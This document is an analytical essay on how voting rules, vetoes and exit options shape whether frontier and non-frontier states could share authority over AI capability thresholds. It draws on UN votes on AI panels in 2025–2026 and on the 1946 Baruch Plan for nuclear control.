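# Voice, veto and exit: how much authority over shared AI thresholds states without frontier AI can hold

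## Why the right to outvote a powerful state can drive it away

Several proposals for controlling artificial intelligence (AI) would have many states decide together when a system is too dangerous to build or release. Suppose that sixty states have signed such a treaty, which requires developers to stop training any system able to do a month of a skilled researcher's work without human help. After a worrying incident, forty-five members vote to lower the limit from a month to a week. Only two members are home to companies that build systems close to the limit. One of those two votes no, and a company on its territory is halfway through a training run that the new limit would end.

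The outvoted state's government can order the company to stop the run, stay in the treaty and quietly let the run continue, or leave. If it leaves, the limit covers fifty-nine states, fifty-eight of which had no such run to stop. Every delegate knows this before the vote, and the negotiators knew it years earlier, when they were deciding whether to have binding votes at all.

The limit in this example is a threshold, meaning a level of AI capability, computing power or risk at which an agreed duty, limit or halt begins. A threshold may trigger only a duty to notify other governments, and losing a vote on that duty matters much less than losing a vote on a halt. A threshold regime is an agreement under which several states set, apply or change thresholds together. The most capable models, called frontier AI, currently come mainly from companies in the United States and China, so these two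 are the frontier AI states. All others are non-frontier states, whether rich like Switzerland or poor like Malawi.

### Voice, binding vote, veto and exit

States can have different degrees of authority over a threshold. Voice is a right to be informed, to speak and to propose, without power to decide. A binding vote can create a duty even for states that voted against it. A veto lets one state, or one defined group, stop a decision alone. If the forty-five states in the example had only voice, they could demand the lower limit, but the two builders would decide. With binding votes, they would get the lower limit, at least formally. If the objecting builder had a veto, the limit would stay at a month.

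A veto protects whatever rule is already in force, even if the builders don't want it. If the treaty had set the limit at a week from the start, a non-frontier state with a veto could have kept it there over the objections of both builders.

Exit covers refusing to join a regime, walking out of its negotiation, and withdrawing from it later. The economist Albert Hirschman paired exit with voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which examines what people do when a firm or an organisation they depend on gets worse. They can leave, or they can complain in the hope of repairing it. Hirschman's voice is broader than a formal right to speak and includes protest and any other pressure from within. An important member's complaints carry more weight when everyone knows it could leave, but they are no longer heard once it has left.

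Governments often use the threat of leaving an international organisation to bargain. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, three or four a year across all countries and organisations. It interprets most of them as a last attempt to bargain after efforts inside the organisation had failed. By some calculations, governments carry out only about 10 per cent of their threats to leave. In 2018 the United States announced that it would quit the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail, but it won lower costs and reversed its decision before the waiting period ended. So a powerful state with no veto may still get a good part of what a veto would have given it, if the others believe it would leave.

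### How international bodies vote

Under unanimity, each state has one vote and any state can block a decision. Under majority rule, each state also has one vote, but more than half of them can carry a decision and no state can block it alone. A supermajority rule requires two thirds, three quarters or more of the votes. Weighted voting gives states different numbers of votes. At the World Bank, for example, a member's votes depend mainly on its share of the capital. Combining weights with a supermajority rule can give a state a veto that isn't written into the treaty, since a state with more than a quarter of the votes can block anything that needs three quarters. Some organisations also group members with a shared interest into chambers and let a majority in any one chamber block a decision.

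Real voting rules are often mixtures that came out of a particular negotiation. A United Nations Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a self-described rough note by a non-expert, the powerful countries insisted on the veto, and the small ones insisted on the high number of votes so that several elected members would also have to agree. Both sides got their protection, but the resulting Council is deadlocked by default.

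*Voting Rules in International Organizations* (Posner and Sykes, 2014) describes a trade-off between two costs. Decision costs are the trouble of collecting enough agreement to act, and exploitation costs are what states lose when others outvote them. Raising the required majority increases decision costs and reduces exploitation costs. In a body of 60 states, a simple majority is 31 votes, two thirds is 40, three quarters is 45 and four fifths is 48. The 45 states in the opening example therefore win under the first three rules and lose under the last.

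When a decision requires unanimity, a state can hold out for payment even if the measure would benefit it. Majority rule removes that veto but lets the winners pass a measure that harms the losers more than it benefits the winners. If forty-five states each gain 1 from a lower limit and one state that builds frontier AI loses 60, the limit passes even though the loss exceeds the combined gains, because equal votes don't reflect how strongly each state cares. Posner and Sykes conclude that every existing system is unsatisfactory and that the problem is more intellectual than political, since nobody has found a rule that permits efficient decisions and also protects members' legitimate interests. They suggest quadratic voting, in which a voter may buy additional votes at a price that rises with the square of the number bought, but concede that it may be too unusual to be adopted soon.

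Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, gathered the voting rules that founders chose for 266 organisations created between 1944 and 2005, about 80 per cent of those that met their definition. About 45 per cent began with majority rule, 35 per cent with unanimity and 20 per cent with weighted votes. They then examined which features of an organisation go with which rule, and three patterns matter for AI.

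Organisations with more founding members are more likely to adopt majority rule instead of unanimity. For an organisation outside security and economics, and with no major power among its founders, the estimated chance of unanimity is about one half with five founding members, a quarter with fifteen, and close to zero beyond forty. A security purpose raises that chance by 48 percentage points. Weighted voting is common where an organisation is useless without certain members. The chance of it rises by 76 points for a bank or fund, 30 for a commodity organisation, and 8 when the founders include a major power. A global threshold regime would have a large membership, a security purpose and two members it could not do without, and the estimates do not show which of these features would decide its voting rule.

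Blake and Payton recorded only one voting rule per organisation, the one its highest body used for ordinary business at the founding, so their data omit vetoes inside smaller councils. The data also cover only organisations that exist, which leaves out any treaty that failed because a major power disliked the voting rule. The bargaining that comes before a rule is easier to see in the International Bauxite Association, a case they mention in passing. Australia was the only developed country among its founders and wanted unanimity. The others would have had the numbers to outvote it, but they agreed to unanimity so that Australia would join.

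### When it pays to stay

A single inequality captures most of Australia's position, and that of the builder in the opening example. A state stays while

B − p·L ≥ X

where B is the benefit of membership, p is the chance that the other members outvote it on a decision that matters, L is its loss if that decision binds it, and X is its outside option, meaning what it can expect if it stays out or leaves, after any penalties. B, L and X are in the same unit. Rearranged, the highest chance of defeat that the state will tolerate is (B − X)/L.

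Suppose B is 10, L is 40 and the outside option, X, is worth 4. The state can accept an expected loss of up to 6, so it stays as long as its chance of losing the vote is no higher than 6/40, or 15 per cent. Now suppose the members agree to deny outsiders advanced chips, or access to their markets, so that X falls to −6. The state can then accept an expected loss of up to 16, and it stays as long as its chance of losing is no higher than 40 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has measured B or L for an AI threshold. A government might even be wrong about the sign of L, if the system it was forced to stop would have done it great harm, but it will act on its own estimate.

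A government convinced that its security depends on its lead in AI might put L at 400 where another would say 40. With X at 4, the chance it tolerates is then only 1.5 per cent, which is close to demanding a veto. Repeated votes have a similar effect. For a state with L at 40, a chance of 0.10 on one vote lowers its expected payoff by 4, to 6, which is still above X. Two such votes lower it by 8, to 2, and the state leaves. AI thresholds are likely to need frequent revision, so a state deciding whether to join has to consider the whole series of votes.

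Powerful states have sometimes readily accepted equal votes because they had little to lose from being outvoted. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar framework for cutting tariffs, gave each member one vote and decided most matters by majority. According to Forethought, Western powers joined anyway because it was mostly a forum for negotiating and because leaving was easy. In the United Nations General Assembly, majorities often outvote the great powers, but those powers made sure at the start that its resolutions would not bind them. In both cases, the chance of being outvoted (p) was high, but the resulting loss (L) was low.

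A veto reduces p to zero, but the remaining condition, B ≥ X, can still fail. The World Trade Organization (WTO) makes new rules by consensus, so the United States can block any of them. Goldstein and Sykes, a political scientist and a legal scholar at Stanford, nonetheless describe an "informal exit" of the United States from the WTO under President Trump, after two decades of frustration in both American parties. They blame the consensus rule in part, because every other member also had a veto and the organisation could not adapt. They also blame the WTO's appeals court, the Appellate Body, for treating its own past rulings as binding. The United States could not veto those rulings, which took effect unless every member agreed to reject them. The case is therefore a poor test of whether a veto alone keeps a state in, though it does suggest that giving every member a veto can lower B for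 all of them.

Pauwelyn (2026), in *A framework for WTO reform*, quotes the observation that WTO members defend consensus so zealously because an automatic dispute process enforces the rules and leaves them few ways out. The harder it is to escape a rule, the more a state will want to control how the rule changes. If that holds for AI, states will probably push harder for a veto under a regime with strong enforcement, which is what most advocates of a halt have in mind, than under one that relies on goodwill.

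It also makes Posner and Sykes's diagnosis look incomplete, because a better voting rule can reduce the losses members inflict on one another but cannot keep a state from leaving if X exceeds B for that state.

### Obeying after a lost vote

The inequality describes a choice that a government makes before it knows how the votes will fall. Once it has been outvoted, the government faces a certain loss and must decide again whether to accept it. Maggi and Morelli (2003) model this second decision in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*. In their model, no outside power enforces the result, so an outvoted state complies only if the future cooperation it would lose by defecting is worth more than what it would gain by defecting now.

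In their smallest example, two states consider a joint step that works only if both take it. The step is worth 1 to each state, but it costs one of them 0.5 and the other 1.2. Their combined net gain is 0.3, so before knowing which of them would bear the higher cost, both would want a rule under which one yes vote is enough. Once they know, the state with the higher cost loses 0.2 by taking the step and nothing by refusing. If the two states will not deal with each other again, it refuses, and the only rule that works is unanimity.

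An outvoted state may still comply if it expects to gain from later decisions. If each state has an independent 50% chance of facing the high cost at every decision, each expects to gain 0.2 per decision under the one-yes rule. The outvoted state therefore weighs a loss of 0.2 today against an expected gain of 0.2 from every later decision. If refusing would end the cooperation for good, it complies as long as it values each decision at least half as much as the one before. A more impatient government, or one that doubts the organisation will last, refuses.

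Maggi and Morelli use the general version of their model to predict that majority rule is easier to sustain when members mostly want the same things and when the organisation decides often, since both make future cooperation more valuable. They also predict that when governments care moderately about the future, the best arrangement is unanimity for high-stakes decisions and majority rule for low-stakes ones, which is roughly how the European Union divides its business. In the model, payments to the losers allow majority rule to last under a wider range of conditions, but no payment scheme can sustain it if governments care too little about the future.

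If a halt fails as soon as one builder ignores it, AI is close to the model's case in which joint action needs everyone who matters. But the model also assumes that states choose the voting rule without knowing which side of future questions they will be on, which fits AI badly. The United States and China already know that a halt would fall on their companies. A state that expects to be in the minority nearly every time has little future cooperation to lose by defecting, so binding votes on AI thresholds would, if anything, be harder than the model suggests.

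Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas tested whether states are more likely to leave organisations with more authority or tougher enforcement, and found no systematic link. Taken at face value, this counts against the idea that binding votes drive members away. States were more likely to withdraw when their preferred policies were further from those of the other members, and when their power had declined relative to theirs.

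Selection may explain part of the puzzle. Governments that fear a strong organisation can stay out of it, or get the voting rule changed before joining, as Australia did, and neither move appears in a count of withdrawals. But the finding also fits the inequality fairly well, because authority raises L for every member, while p is high only for the outlier. A state that usually votes with the majority can accept very strong institutions because it seldom loses. On this reading, a threshold regime endangers itself by giving binding votes to a majority whose view of AI differs greatly from the builders' view. The danger would shrink if the builders came to share everyone else's fears.

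### Non-frontier states can stay away too

The inequality also applies to states without frontier AI. A non-frontier state that joins a threshold regime may have to open its data centres to inspectors or restrict what its companies can buy and train. In return, it wants protection from systems built elsewhere. If the frontier states can veto every limit that would provide that protection, B shrinks while the duties remain, and the state may do better outside. One such state staying out would do the regime little harm, but a hundred would do much more, and so might a single state whose factories make equipment that chip production depends on.

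In *Insuring the weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue that states join organisations in which others can outvote them because they first bargain for a way out. Among organisations created between 1945 and 2014, they found that withdrawal clauses are more common where decisions go by majority or weighted vote than where they need unanimity. Each member starts with some gain from the policies agreed at the founding, but the voting majority can later shift an amount from the minority to itself. If the minority is free to leave, it will do so once that amount exceeds its original gain. A majority that wants to keep the minority will therefore take less than that, so the clause can work even if no one uses it. When the European Union expanded eastward, after its members had given up most of their vetoes, the incoming states asked for a right to leave and got one.

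"Weak" here describes a state's position in the vote. Daßler and colleagues note that a materially strong state can be weak in this sense if its preferences lie far from the other members'. In a body of sixty states with equal votes, the United States and China would be the weak members, and an exit clause would insure them against the other fifty-eight. If votes were weighted by computing power, the clause would insure the fifty-eight. Under either rule, making exit lawful with few penalties raises X, so the clause that persuades a builder to sign also makes it easier for that builder to leave when it loses. In the worked example, raising X from −6 to 4 cuts the chance of defeat that a state will tolerate from 40 per cent to 15.

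## What the United States and China have accepted on AI at the United Nations

Each of the 193 members of the United Nations General Assembly has one vote, so other states can already outvote the United States and China on AI. They outvoted the United States twice in 2026. Neither vote obliged the United States to do anything, because the Assembly's resolutions on AI are only recommendations.

The Assembly's main binding power concerns money. It sets each member's share of the UN budget, and a member that falls two full years behind on its payments loses its vote. In 1985 the US Congress decided to withhold part of the American contribution until votes on the budget reflected what each member paid. The Assembly kept equal votes, but in December 1986 it agreed that the committee that shapes the budget in advance would work by consensus. This gave the United States something close to a veto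 over spending plans without amending the UN Charter. No AI resolution has involved comparable stakes.

### The panel and the Dialogue

The first General Assembly resolution on AI came from the United States in March 2024. It called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, and 123 countries co-sponsored it, including China. A Chinese-led resolution on closing the gap in access to AI followed that July. Both were non-binding and passed by consensus, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*. Consensus at the UN means that no member asks for a vote, so a resolution can pass this way even if some governments dislike it but stay silent.

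In September 2024 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy, and with it decided to set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Negotiations over the details began in New York in January 2025, and the plans shrank somewhat. The 4 June draft gave fewer details about both bodies than earlier versions had (CADE, *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, 2025). The 24 June draft stated explicitly that the resolution covers only non-military AI (Digital Watch, *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, 2025). The General Assembly adopted the final text on 26 August 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *UN General Assembly adopted resolution on establishment of Independent International Scientific Panel*, 2025).

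The panel's forty experts write an annual report that draws together existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They cannot inspect laboratories or demand companies' test results. The Dialogue is a meeting for policy discussion and "consensus-building". Neither body can bind anyone, so both offer states only voice.

The United States let the panel pass without a vote in August 2025, although it was willing to vote alone on other matters. At the same meeting, the American delegate demanded a recorded vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and lost 114 to 1, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. So the Trump administration either did not mind the panel much or did not yet think it worth opposing.

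Developing countries spoke through the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 states that negotiates jointly on economic questions. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the bloc, said it had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations and warned the others not to mistake this for giving up its priorities. He named two of them, help building national AI capacity and meaningful participation in AI processes. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus and stressed the panel's scientific independence. In the UN's summary, neither speaker mentioned limits on what companies may build.

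### The United States begins to vote no

American opposition first appeared in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, including military AI. In 2024 the United States voted for a resolution on the military use of AI. In 2025, after the change of administration, it voted against a similar one, together with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The American delegation objected that the text risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over a critical technology. The United States also voted against a second resolution, on the dangers of integrating AI into nuclear command and control. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* connects these votes with President Trump's call to win a race for dominance in AI, and with claims by industry leaders that even mild international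 controls would threaten their work. The association campaigns for arms control, so it is not a neutral judge of motive, but the delegation's objection is consistent with its reading.

Recorded votes are common in that committee. According to a United Nations (2025) summary, 49 of the session's 63 texts went to a recorded vote. The change came in February 2026, when the United States extended its objection to the panel, which it had let through six months earlier.

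The Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended forty people for the General Assembly to appoint to the scientific panel on AI. The American delegate asked for a recorded vote on the list. She called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should return to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also objected to any attempt to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition in this century. The Assembly appointed all forty by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Guterres called the result "a foundational step toward global scientific understanding of AI", according to the Associated Press's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on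 the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the 193 members did not vote. Ukraine abstained mainly over the Russian expert on the list, Andrei Neznamov. Its delegate saw Neznamov's links with Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank, as a possible conflict of interest. The delegate supported the panel itself and had joined a European Union statement welcoming it, so the abstention makes Ukraine look closer to the US position than it was.

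The Republic (2026), an Indiana newspaper, reported that two of the panel's forty members are American and two are Chinese, so the two frontier AI states supply a tenth of the panel. The Americans are Vipin Kumar, who works on data mining and high-performance computing, and Martha Palmer, who works on how computers capture the meaning of words. The Chinese members are Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, and Wang Jian, a specialist in cloud computing. All members serve in a personal capacity, so on paper no government instructs them.

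The panel's supporters wanted different things from it. China asked it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. Iran wanted the voice of developing countries heard. Britain urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and then publish those procedures. Mexico praised the balance of the list of members and regretted that anyone had called a vote on it.

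### Geneva, and a quarrel over a summary

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the process and produced a written summary, which no government has to follow. In preparation, the Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, had held an informal meeting of the Assembly on the panel's work on 19 June (transcript in United Nations, 2026). On 25 June, shortly before the Dialogue, senior American officials publicly rejected the idea of governing AI through the UN.

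The co-chairs' summary has no legal force, but when Russia brought a follow-up resolution to the Assembly that autumn, other delegations complained that the draft quoted it selectively. Russia was also accused of creating parallel negotiations and paying too much attention to open-source technology. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, listed these complaints before the vote and said that Russia had removed the most troublesome passages and taken up proposals from several regional groups. РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), a report by a Russian legal news agency, gives his account.

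The draft was meant to review the first year of the panel and the Dialogue, this time among governments, and to confirm members' support for both. It affirmed a central coordinating role for the UN in the global discussion of AI and called for technology transfer, stronger digital sovereignty and the protection of cultural and linguistic diversity. It left out military uses. *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a report in the Moscow daily Коммерсантъ, lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors and notes a clause on respecting human rights throughout the life of an AI system.

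The Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions and includes every member, approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. Reports date the decision to 25 November 2026, but the first Russian reports appeared when it was still the evening of the 24th in New York. Reports also differ on the number of abstentions. The Russian outlets, which rely on Chumakov, give 42, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) cites the UN's press release and gives 47. The higher figure is probably right, because it implies that 183 members took part, the same number as in a vote on sand and dust storms at that session and one fewer than in a vote on trade. The lower figure implies 178.

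The draft has committee approval but becomes a resolution of the Assembly only if the full Assembly adopts it. The Assembly was due to take it up in December, and no vote had been reported by 5 December.

### Who opposed the Russian draft, and why

The text drew 57 votes against, compared with 2 in February, mostly for reasons other than support for the American position. The American delegation complained that the text favoured certain technologies and approaches, presumably open-source ones, given the complaints Chumakov had listed. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to steer a separate UN process on digital policy before discussions there had properly begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Japan, Switzerland, Norway and Paraguay also voted no, and Britain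 said that the division itself showed a lack of consensus. Most of these governments had supported the panel and the Dialogue, and opposed the text because they thought it interfered with that arrangement.

Chumakov gave a different explanation. In *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he contrasted Western obstruction with support from countries that want a digital future without being "dictated to by a handful of states and corporations". He also said that some opponents disliked the draft's emphasis on helping developing countries and its concern about the concentration of technology. He may be partly right, since technology transfer has long divided rich and poor states at the UN. But Russia was also at war with Ukraine and had North Korea as a co-sponsor, and many European governments would have looked hard for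 reasons to refuse a text sponsored by those two countries.

Governments outside both camps had their own reasons. Mexico voted yes but asked everyone to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue, which was close to the European complaint. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money that developing and least developed countries would need to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue. A right to speak in Geneva or New York is worth little to a government that can't afford to send specialists there. Cuba said that developing countries need a real part in creating AI and setting its rules.

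The Group of 77 did not vote as a bloc. It has more than 130 members and the draft got 79 votes, so over fifty members abstained, stayed away or voted no. This affects any forecast of how non-frontier states would use a binding vote. In the opening example, forty-five states united behind a lower limit, but in November the real coalition split over procedure and money, even though the text was written largely for its benefit.

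The result also depended on the voting rule. Second Committee decisions need a majority of members present and voting, and abstentions don't count. The draft therefore passed with 79 of the 136 votes cast, or 58 per cent, although those 79 states were only 41 per cent of the UN's membership. A two-thirds rule would have required 91 votes, 12 more than the draft received, and an absolute majority of all members would have required 97. Under the committee's rule, two fifths of a threshold regime's members could impose a halt if enough of the others abstained.

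### The American alternative to the UN

The United States explained its alternative in June 2026 at the second summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that works on AI supply chains, from minerals to chips. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports two speeches. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic growth, announced a Declaration on AI Opportunity and said that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction". He offered "innovation sovereignty" in place of digital sovereignty, meaning that a country should aim to contribute to new breakthroughs and trade with trusted partners for the rest, rather than try to build every layer of the technology at home. Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, called global governance of AI a myth, whether through the UN or the "so-called" World AI Cooperation Organisation,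 a Chinese project. He said that more than twenty countries supported the American initiative.

Those countries have signed a declaration, and neither speech mentioned any vote in which they could overrule the United States. But Pax Silica does offer them access to American technology and investment, which they value. It may also change the bargaining over a future threshold regime. If states that control parts of the chip supply chain are already tied to Washington, they will be harder to recruit into a coalition that denies chips to a builder outside the regime. In the inequality, this raises the American outside option (X) and so lowers the chance of defeat that the United States would tolerate.

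The United States has been willing to talk directly with China. Axios reported in September 2026 that, after a summit that month, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to a December column by Catherine Thorbecke, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America pointed out that no written statement released after the talks included this.

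A dialogue between two governments cannot produce a rule that either opposes, so each has a veto by default. The other 191 UN members have no formal part in it, not even voice. The Trump administration has shown interest in shared limits on AI only in this setting, where nobody can outvote it.

### Where China could be outvoted

China's public position is friendlier to the UN. It led one of the two resolutions of 2024, it spoke in favour of capacity-building when the Assembly appointed the panel, and The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes it as "not opposed" to international oversight within the UN framework. None of the reports on the Russian draft gives China's vote. Not being opposed is a modest commitment, and the condition "within the UN framework" commits China to even less, because no body in that framework can at present impose an AI limit that China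 has voted against. Other states can outvote China in the General Assembly, but the Assembly cannot bind it on AI. The Security Council can bind every member, but China has a veto there.

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025 at an AI conference in Shanghai, the city that China offered as its seat. The proposal addresses what the Group of 77 has asked for in its statements, above all access to AI and help in building capacity. Li's announcement contained no voting rule. A founding treaty that let a majority of members set limits for Chinese companies would be much stronger evidence of China's intentions than its speeches at the UN, but China has not promised such a treaty there.

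Outside AI, China has accepted rules under which it can lose disputes. When it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, it submitted to rulings that a losing state could not block. In 2014 it lost a case over its export restrictions on rare earths, metals that electronics manufacturers need, and the following year it lifted the quotas and duties. China gave up this strategic tool perhaps because it gained so much from the trading system. But in 2016 an arbitral tribunal under the UN's law of the sea convention rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea. China had refused to take part in the case, and it declared the award void.

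Judges or arbitrators decided both cases, so they are only loosely comparable to a vote. They suggest that China's answer depends on how much it stands to lose, as the inequality would predict. Beijing would probably see a halt to its best AI systems as closer to the sea case than to the metals case. This is a guess, because nobody has asked China to accept such a halt at the UN, and its government has not said what it would do.

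### Yes votes that cost nothing

Supporting the expert panel is very weak evidence that a government would agree to be bound. A government willing to accept majority votes on AI thresholds had good reason to support the panel, but so did one that would never accept them and wanted to look cooperative. China's record at the UN is consistent with either position.

The American refusal is more informative, since a state that refuses a body with no power over it will presumably refuse one that has some. The delegation's remark about "starting down" a path to global governance suggests that it objected to what such bodies might lead to. The United States seems to be reacting to a loss it expects from future votes.

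Another possible explanation is that this administration votes against a great deal at the UN. At the November session it opposed a text on sand and dust storms, which passed by 179 to 3, because the text mentioned meetings in Tehran. It opposed a text on trade and development, which passed by 134 to 3, partly because it held that such talks belong elsewhere, such as in the World Trade Organization. It was also leaving several international bodies. Some of its hostility to the panel surely reflects hostility to the UN itself. The two explanations are hard to separate, but the administration's complaint about "centralized control" over a critical technology would apply to a binding regime wherever its members met.

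American policy has also changed quickly. The United States wrote the first AI resolution in 2024, allowed the panel to be created in August 2025 and voted against appointing its members in February 2026. The last two decisions came under the same president. A treaty meant to last for decades would have to survive several such changes, and a frontier AI state's signature under one government is weak evidence of how that state will act under the next.

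There is also little evidence of how non-frontier states would vote on a binding threshold. Their speeches at the UN focused on access, money, capacity and a part in making the rules, and the Assembly has never voted on a binding level of capability or computing power at which development must stop. It is quite possible that many of the 79 would vote against a strict threshold for fear that it would preserve the present gap between them and the states building frontier AI. In that case, the opening example overstates the risk to the United States and China of a majority voting for halts, and they would have more to fear from a majority that demanded their technology.

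## Nuclear weapons: a control plan without a veto and a ban without the nuclear powers

The United Nations has never voted on a binding limit for AI, but governments have argued since 1946 about who should decide on limits for nuclear weapons. They have tried three ways of dividing authority between nuclear-armed states and everyone else. The United States first offered to give up its bombs under an international authority, provided no state could veto the punishment of violators. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five states keep their weapons and gave each of them a veto over amendments. In 2017, 122 states adopted a complete ban after negotiations that every nuclear-armed state boycotted.

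### What the 1946 authority would have owned

Only the United States had atomic bombs when the General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946. The Commission had twelve members and could only make recommendations. On 14 June the American delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a plan adapted from a State Department report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The committee assumed that inspection alone could not control national atomic programmes, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI. The committee therefore wanted an international body to run the dangerous activities itself.

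Baruch called this body the International Atomic Development Authority. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed that it manage every plant making fissionable material in dangerous quantities and own what those plants produced. It would also control the world's uranium and thorium, and only it could research atomic explosives. Countries could still run research reactors, use radioactive tracers and produce some nuclear power, under licence and inspection. Baruch expected this to make cheating easier to spot, because any dangerous plant that the Authority did not run would be illegal.

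Baruch expected the threshold between dangerous and harmless work to move. He asked for "constant re-examination" of it as conditions changed and scientists made new discoveries, but did not say how the Authority's members would vote on moving it.

Baruch also wanted the dangerous plants spread around the world. The Acheson-Lilienthal committee had explained that this would leave each side with some plants if the system collapsed. The committee was trying to give the main powers similar outside options, so that none would gain much by breaking the agreement.

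### Punishment without a veto

Baruch listed five kinds of violation, from illegal possession of a bomb to running a dangerous project without a licence, and wanted the treaty to fix penalties for them in advance. But under the UN Charter, a permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed its own punishment. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", he told the Commission. He wanted to remove the veto only for atomic energy, mainly because a violator could arm itself quickly. A government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb in twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

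Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet counterproposal five days later. As Zaidi and Dafoe summarise it, states would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, each government would punish violators under its own law, and the Security Council would oversee the system with its veto intact. Since only the United States had bombs to destroy, it would have had to disarm before anyone knew whether inspection worked.

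The Soviet Union had good reason to expect to lose votes, because Poland was the only other Commission member that sided with it. In March 1947 Gromyko told the Security Council that a majority in the control agency might make one-sided decisions, and that the Soviet people could not count on its goodwill. The Soviet Union also complained that the plan would not eliminate the bomb until a series of slow and difficult conditions had been met, according to a parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand.

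Those conditions protected the United States. It would hand over its activities in stages, beginning with a survey of uranium deposits that would expose Soviet secrets while requiring little of the United States. If the early stages went badly, the United States could stop and keep its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", which the United States would keep while asking the Soviet Union to surrender its written one. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, made a similar criticism at the time, saying that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the plan required it to show both before the United States decided whether to continue.

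### The vote of December 1946

TIME's *Atomic Age* reported that by December Britain, Canada and the Netherlands had expressed displeasure at American inflexibility, and only Australia and Brazil still supported Baruch's demand for an immediate showdown. Baruch then accepted a Canadian amendment that sent his proposals back to a working committee for redrafting, and the committee agreed on everything except the veto.

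When the full Commission met on 30 December, Gromyko objected again that the veto clause violated the Charter and undermined the Security Council, according to Kihss (1946) in a dispatch for the New York Herald Tribune. But Gromyko also said it was "indisputable" that the inspection bodies should work under their own rules, with majority decisions in appropriate cases. The Soviet Union was therefore willing, at least in its public statements, to be outvoted on inspections, but it refused to be outvoted on punishment.

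The Dutch delegate suggested a separate vote on the veto clause, which would have shown how far the members agreed on everything else, but then dropped the idea. The report passed by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Some later accounts differ on the details. OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, dates the vote to 31 December, and Zaidi and Dafoe place it in the Security Council. The distinction between the two bodies matters because nobody had a veto in the Commission, but its report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did. The plan to remove the veto therefore could not become law without the consent of the states that held it. The Council asked for a second report in March 1947, and by then, according to OSTI, the plan was already a dead letter.

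### Did the veto clause matter?

Several prominent Americans thought the veto Baruch opposed was unimportant. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the UN would collapse and a veto there would make little difference. Wallace argued that the other signatories could then take whatever action they thought necessary, including war. The Commission's own report similarly noted that a grave violation might give rise to the right of self-defence under the Charter. Zaidi and Dafoe agree with the critics and call the veto "strategically irrelevant". They add that Baruch had so strongly emphasised the veto's importance when addressing the American public that he left himself little room to compromise.

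The critics were probably right about a violation by the Soviet Union or the United States, but a veto can also protect a smaller state from penalties short of war. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and the panel closed.

The Council has once worked around this problem. In 2015 it adopted a resolution that lifted sanctions on Iran but would restore them if a party to the nuclear deal complained, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, which would bring the sanctions back, and no other member could use its veto to stop them. Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month. Russia and China refused to recognise the result, although they had accepted the arrangement in 2015 for use against another country.

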